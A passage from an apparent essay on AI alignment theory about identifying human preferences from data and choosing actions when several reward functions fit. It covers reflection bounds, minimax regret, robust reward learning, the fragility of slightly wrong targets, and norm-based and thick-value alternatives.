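Recording who gave each answer helps a great deal. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split could come from random answers, lasting disagreement, or people who have no preference but had to choose. Letting raters abstain reveals the people with no preference. Asking the same people twice reveals lasting disagreement, provided they aren't just repeating their first answer from memory. In the table, indifferent raters would contradict themselves 50% of the time, and raters in either of the other populations 34%.

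Two answers per person therefore can't distinguish the population for which X is better from the one for which Y is better, but three can. In the first population, 26% of people would choose X all three times, compared with 23% in the second.

If a company knows which group each rater belongs to, it can use a method from Shirali and colleagues, which asks one person from each group and keeps only the cases in which they all agree. The population for which X is better can be divided into three equal groups, one that strongly favors X and two that mildly favor Y. The three people asked all choose X $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 8.1\%$ of the time and all choose Y $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 4.9\%$ of the time. The logarithm of $8.1/4.9$, about 0.50, equals the sum of the three groups' differences in value.

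Asking people to choose among more options can also help. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) finds that, in a standard model of varying preferences, choices among three options can reveal whether people who like one answer also tend to like another, but choices between two can't. The scale of the utilities remains arbitrary in this model, but a single multiplier for the whole population is harmless because it changes every total in the same proportion.

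The main difficulty is that each person has a separate multiplier, and knowing who gave which answer doesn't remove these multipliers. Suppose Ann chooses the park over the library 95% of the time, and Bob chooses the library 88% of the time. Two explanations fit these choices. If Ann and Bob are equally reliable, her preference is 1.5 times as strong as his, and the park has the higher total. If Ann is three times as reliable as Bob, her preference is only half as strong as his, and the library has the higher total.

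Lotteries don't let us compare Ann's gains with Bob's either. Harsanyi explains how Ann's choices between lotteries reveal whether one improvement matters more to her than another, but these choices only compare her own gains with each other. If Ann and Bob rate their feelings from 0 to 10, we can compare their ratings if we assume that an 8 means the same to both. If we ask what they would pay, we need to know how much a dollar matters to each of them, as in the dispute between Robbins and his opponents.

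People who know that a system will add up their reported intensities also have a reason to exaggerate. Ann could get her park by claiming to want it three times as much. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe voting rules that remove this incentive by recording only which option each person prefers in each decision. But those rules don't account for how much the low-income students need to hear about the grant.

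## How can one act when the data leave a set of candidates?

An AI system may have to act while several candidate targets still fit all the data. Its designers don't always need to know which candidate is right. Even a modest assumption can rule out many candidates.

### Bounds on where reflection leads

Suppose 62% of a town's residents support a policy, and 48% support it after a weekend of deliberation. The idealized target is what they would support after far more deliberation than anyone could arrange. Unless we assume something about how their views would keep changing, final support could be anything from 0 to 100%.

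Now assume that each later round of deliberation moves support at most half as far as the round before. The first round moved it 14 points, so the next can move it at most 7, the one after that 3.5, and so on. These later moves add up to at most 14 points, which puts final support between 34% and 62%. More generally, if the first round moves support by $d$ and each later move is at most $r$ times the previous one, the later moves add up to at most

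$$d(r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots) = \frac{dr}{1-r}.$$

| Each move is at most this share of the last | Final support |
|---|---|
| One eighth | 46% to 50% |
| One quarter | 43% to 53% |
| One half | 34% to 62% |
| Three quarters | 6% to 90% |
| Four fifths | 0% to 100% |

A designer can conclude that supporters would end up in the minority only by assuming a share below one eighth. Stating that threshold lets other people judge whether they believe the assumption.

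Economists do something similar when they compare places that adopted a policy with places that didn't. The usual method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth instead let the trends diverge after the policy by up to $M$ times the largest divergence before it. In an example from *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), the conclusion that a policy had a positive effect holds until $M$ reaches about 2. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalizes the method so that researchers can use the average earlier divergence instead of the largest. For endless deliberation, the limit on each move would have to shrink over successive rounds. If every round could move support as far as the largest move seen so far, four more rounds could take it from 48% to either 0 or 100%.

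The changes from one round of reflection to the next arguably do shrink, because people hear the strongest arguments first and later rounds mostly refine them. This happens in some repeated procedures. In *Development of a comprehensive measure of reproductive coercion and abuse*, a panel rated draft survey questions in three rounds, and average agreement rose from 76% to 81% to 82%. But the panelists rated much the same questions each time, whereas long reflection would bring new arguments and experiences.

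A new kind of experience can change people's views more than an earlier one did. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a public policy in groups of three. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked questions without taking sides. Their views moved by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale during this reflection, then by 0.55 during the group discussion. These averages measure the size of individual changes, which can cancel out in a total, so they don't refute an assumption about total support. But they make it risky to assume that a later round must matter less. However, participants who watched an unrelated video instead of reflecting moved about as far overall (0.79 points, compared with 0.73), so the reflection seems to have affected when people changed their minds more than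 how much.

A second weekend in the town could refute the halving assumption by moving support more than 7 points. If it moved support only to 45%, the assumption would survive and final support would have to lie between 42% and 48%, leaving supporters in the minority. But no number of weekends can show that the next move will be smaller, so halving remains an identifying assumption. The assumption also depends on what counts as a round. If the moves halve every weekend, views hardly change after a few months. But if they halve every decade, the designer needs to know how far the first decade would move views, which one weekend doesn't reveal.

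### Choosing an action

Suppose the remaining candidates are two reward functions, and the system has three possible actions.

| Action | Value under the first candidate | Value under the second candidate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| B | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A system that was certain of the first candidate would choose A. If the second candidate were true, it would get −10 when it could have had 10, a regret of 20. Action C is never the best, but its regret is at most 6. Under the minimax regret rule, the system picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is C.

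Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, defends this rule on the grounds that a choice with a small largest regret is close to optimal whichever candidate is true. He contrasts it with maximin, which picks the action with the best worst outcome. If a new policy is worth −1 under one candidate and 50 under the other, and the status quo is worth 0 under both, maximin keeps the status quo to avoid losing 1. Minimax regret adopts the policy, because keeping the status quo could mean missing out on 50. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a broad class of choices between a new policy and the status quo, a maximin planner can ignore the data and never adopt the policy.

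When a decision can be divided, the minimax-regret choice is often to divide it. Suppose the benefit of a new treatment lies somewhere between −10 and 30 per patient. If doctors give it to 75% of patients, the average regret is at most 7.5. In the worst cases, either a quarter of patients miss a benefit of 30 or three quarters suffer a loss of 10. Manski compares this to an investor's diversified portfolio. For a decision that can't be divided, the same rule amounts to tossing a weighted coin, which many people would find an odd way to settle an important question.

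The standard objection to minimax regret is that its choice can depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose the system discovers action D, worth −30 under the first candidate and 30 under the second. The best value under the second candidate is now 30, so the largest regrets become 40 for A, 20 for B, 26 for C and 40 for D. The rule switches from C to B, although the values of B and C haven't changed. In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious flaw. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), any option that is best under some candidate can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable option.

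Manski replied in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that the rule still never leads to a dominated choice, meaning one that another option at least equals under every candidate and beats under some. That is a fair defense when the options are fixed, but it is less reassuring when a powerful AI keeps inventing new options, or when somebody who wants B can get it by adding D to the list. The rule may also fail to give a single answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that, when the identified set is wide enough, infinitely many ways of using the data minimize the largest regret, and these can recommend different choices from the same data.

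Averaging under a prior avoids Chernoff's objection. If the first candidate has probability $p$, action A is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ on average, which exceeds C's 4 when $p$ is above 0.7. A designer who starts with $p$ at 0.75 will choose A and a colleague who starts with $p$ at 0.65 will choose C, and more data of the same kind won't settle their disagreement. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, consider a compromise for central banks, which is to average over the quantities that data can inform and take the worst case over the rest. In the survey with missing answers, this would mean averaging over the share of yes answers among respondents and taking the worst case over the whole range from 0 to 100% for everyone else.

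Averaging and minimax regret both require the two candidates to use the same units. A perfectly rational person's choices don't reveal those units, so the first candidate could just as well assign 40 to A, −40 to B and 16 to C. The largest regrets are then 20, 80 and 24, and minimax regret picks A. Averaging at even odds also switches from C to A. Ann and Bob's town had the same problem when choosing between a park and a library, but here it arises for two hypotheses about one person.

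A system could avoid assigning probabilities to the candidates or comparing their units by acting only where they all agree. The two candidates disagree about how to rank every pair of A, B and C. But both rank C above doing nothing, which is worth 0 under each, so the system can take C if the alternative is to do nothing. The same rule rejects the policy worth −1 under one candidate and 50 under the other. As the set grows, a single strange candidate can more easily block every action, and doing nothing can also be a serious mistake. In a related result, Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, in the problems they study, no rule for making decisions from data is dominated when the data leave open which option is better, however eccentric the rule is.

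Minimax regret seems the best of these rules for a system that has to act, if the list of options is fixed and there is a defensible common scale. Requiring agreement makes more sense as an extra check before an irreversible action. Neither rule can make up for a set of candidates that is too large. If the set contains the negative of every reward function in it, every policy risks at least half of the worst possible regret.

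### Learning a reward function for the worst case

Most methods for learning rewards pick one of the reward functions that fit the data and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever output has the smallest worst-case loss over all of them. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of candidates and $L(r,x)$ the loss from output $x$ if $r$ is the true reward function. Their choice is

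$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x).$$

The output $x$ can be a policy, a prediction or a reward function, depending on what the designer needs. The worst-case loss that remains shows how inadequate the data are for that purpose. This loss is more informative than Skalse and colleagues' test, which shows only whether the ambiguity is harmless.

In a demonstration, a simulated person values passing balls, squares and triangles on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm isn't given these values. It has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left, using six pieces of feedback such as which of two journeys she prefers. The true difference is 0.39, but the reward functions that fit the feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrarily chosen candidate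 could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which way she would rather steer. If a system had to choose for her, its worst-case regret would be 0.62 for steering right and 1.02 for steering left, so minimax regret favors right. She does prefer right in this case, but the rule would also select right if her true difference were −0.62, when she would prefer left.

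Lazzati and Metelli also point out that the safest reward function to report may be one that the data have ruled out. If the data show that someone values a sunny day at either 0 or 10, reporting 5 limits the error to 5, even though 5 is certainly wrong. A designer who uses this method is therefore no longer trying to find the person's true values.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among the candidates. When the data are demonstrations, the method requires assuming that the person's result falls short of the best possible one by at most a stated amount. A limit that is too small may exclude the true reward function, and one that is large enough excludes nothing. The method therefore still depends on an assumption about human error, but a weaker one than a full description of the person's planner.

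### What a slightly wrong target can cost

A system that maximizes a single learned target can do great harm even when the target is almost entirely right. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that controls two switches at a railroad junction.

| Setting | Value to people | Value the AI learned |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
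| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI has learned three of the four values correctly, but it will still cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state of the world perfect, a target that is wrong about one state can lead to the worst state. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so a target could be right about 99.9999% of them and still lead to disaster. If states vary continuously, a harmful target can pass any test that tolerates even a tiny rate of disagreement, because its errors can be confined to a very narrow region around the worst state. Limiting the size of rewards helped in the bus example, but it doesn't help here because every value is already between 0 and 1.

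Getting the list of values right doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the AI that runs a restaurant's kitchen cares about the same two things as the owners, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but weighs them differently. It may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. The AI will at least avoid any option that it could improve on one measure without losing on the other, so the worst outcome is the worst of the remaining options, and how bad that is depends on what options are available.

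These theorems show that disastrous targets exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that the targets in their proofs for continuous states aren't natural, and that estimating the probability of disaster would require a prior over the targets that training produces. The theorems also describe what happens as a system's power to optimize grows without limit. They are still a good reason not to treat a high rate of agreement with people as proof that a target is safe to maximize.

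Keeping more than one candidate would help at the junction, but only if the designers know which values are in doubt. If the AI treats both columns of the table as candidates, minimax regret sends both trains straight, with a regret of at most 0.1. Suppose instead that the AI has only the learned column, and that one unidentified value of the four could really be anything from 0 to 1. Going straight then risks a regret of 1.0, because it might really be worth 0 while the crash is worth 1. Choosing the crash risks only 0.9, so minimax regret picks the crash.

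Cross and colleagues suggest designs that optimize less hard, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of actions. With a million settings and one false value, a system that chose from the top 1% would cause the crash about once in 10,000 decisions, while a maximizer would cause it every time. The system would usually miss the best setting, and it would lose most of its protection if false values were common among the settings that looked best.

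### Aiming at something else

Some researchers would give up on recovering a complete target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. This leaves open whether a system needs a full account of anyone's preferences.

The most modest alternative is to learn what people want from one task at a time. A system that recommends driving routes needs to estimate how drivers weigh time against tolls, but not what they would want after a thousand years of reflection. This largely avoids the choice of an idealization procedure, and the reward functions that fit drivers' past choices will often agree about the best route. Even so, the system needs an assumption about mistakes to distinguish a driver who likes a slow road from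 one who doesn't know a faster one. The approach also works less well as the system becomes more capable, because it may find unfamiliar ways to do a familiar task. For example, if it could save every driver two minutes by sending traffic past a school, their past choices might not show whether they would accept that.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. They were criticizing what they call the preferentist approach, which Smart and colleagues summarize as the view that preferences adequately represent human values. A pharmacist's duties don't depend on what each customer would want after ideal reflection, so a system in that role could do its job without knowing anyone's idealized target.

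Observing pharmacists wouldn't fully identify their norms, though. "Never reveal a patient's prescriptions" and "never reveal them unless a life is at stake" predict the same behavior until a life is at stake. People can settle this by agreeing on which norm they want. Because they are making the rule themselves, there is no hidden fact that the data could fail to reveal. This advantage over an idealized target lasts until an unforeseen case comes up. The system then has to follow the literal rule, ask, or work out what people would have agreed to. Working that out requires someone to specify who takes part in the imagined negotiation, what they know and how long they talk, which is an idealization procedure for a group.

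Others want a richer description of values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would include people's reasons and the norms around them, and would restrict what can count as a value roughly as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. One person may put her career before her relationships out of ambition, and another because of social pressure. Both would rank the outcomes the same way, but a thick model would distinguish them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

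They argue that preferences are not neutral data. Someone has to decide what counts as "full information", and a preference ordering doesn't contain the answer. An interviewer also has infinitely many comparisons to choose from, so choosing which to ask about takes some theory of what people value. Both points seem right, and they suggest that collecting more preferences would not be enough to identify an idealized target.

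But a thick model must also be fitted to a particular person. Fitting it requires data that show whether ambition or pressure explains her choice, and her own account settles this only if she is sincere and understands herself. A rule that addictions and passing fads aren't values is an identifying assumption, much like Lewis's principle of charity.

Idealization also comes up when people's values change. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish a real reconsideration of what matters from drift or manipulation, partly by asking whether the person would endorse the change after further reflection. As with Carlsmith's altruist and the novel, the answer can depend on whether the person reflects before or after the change.
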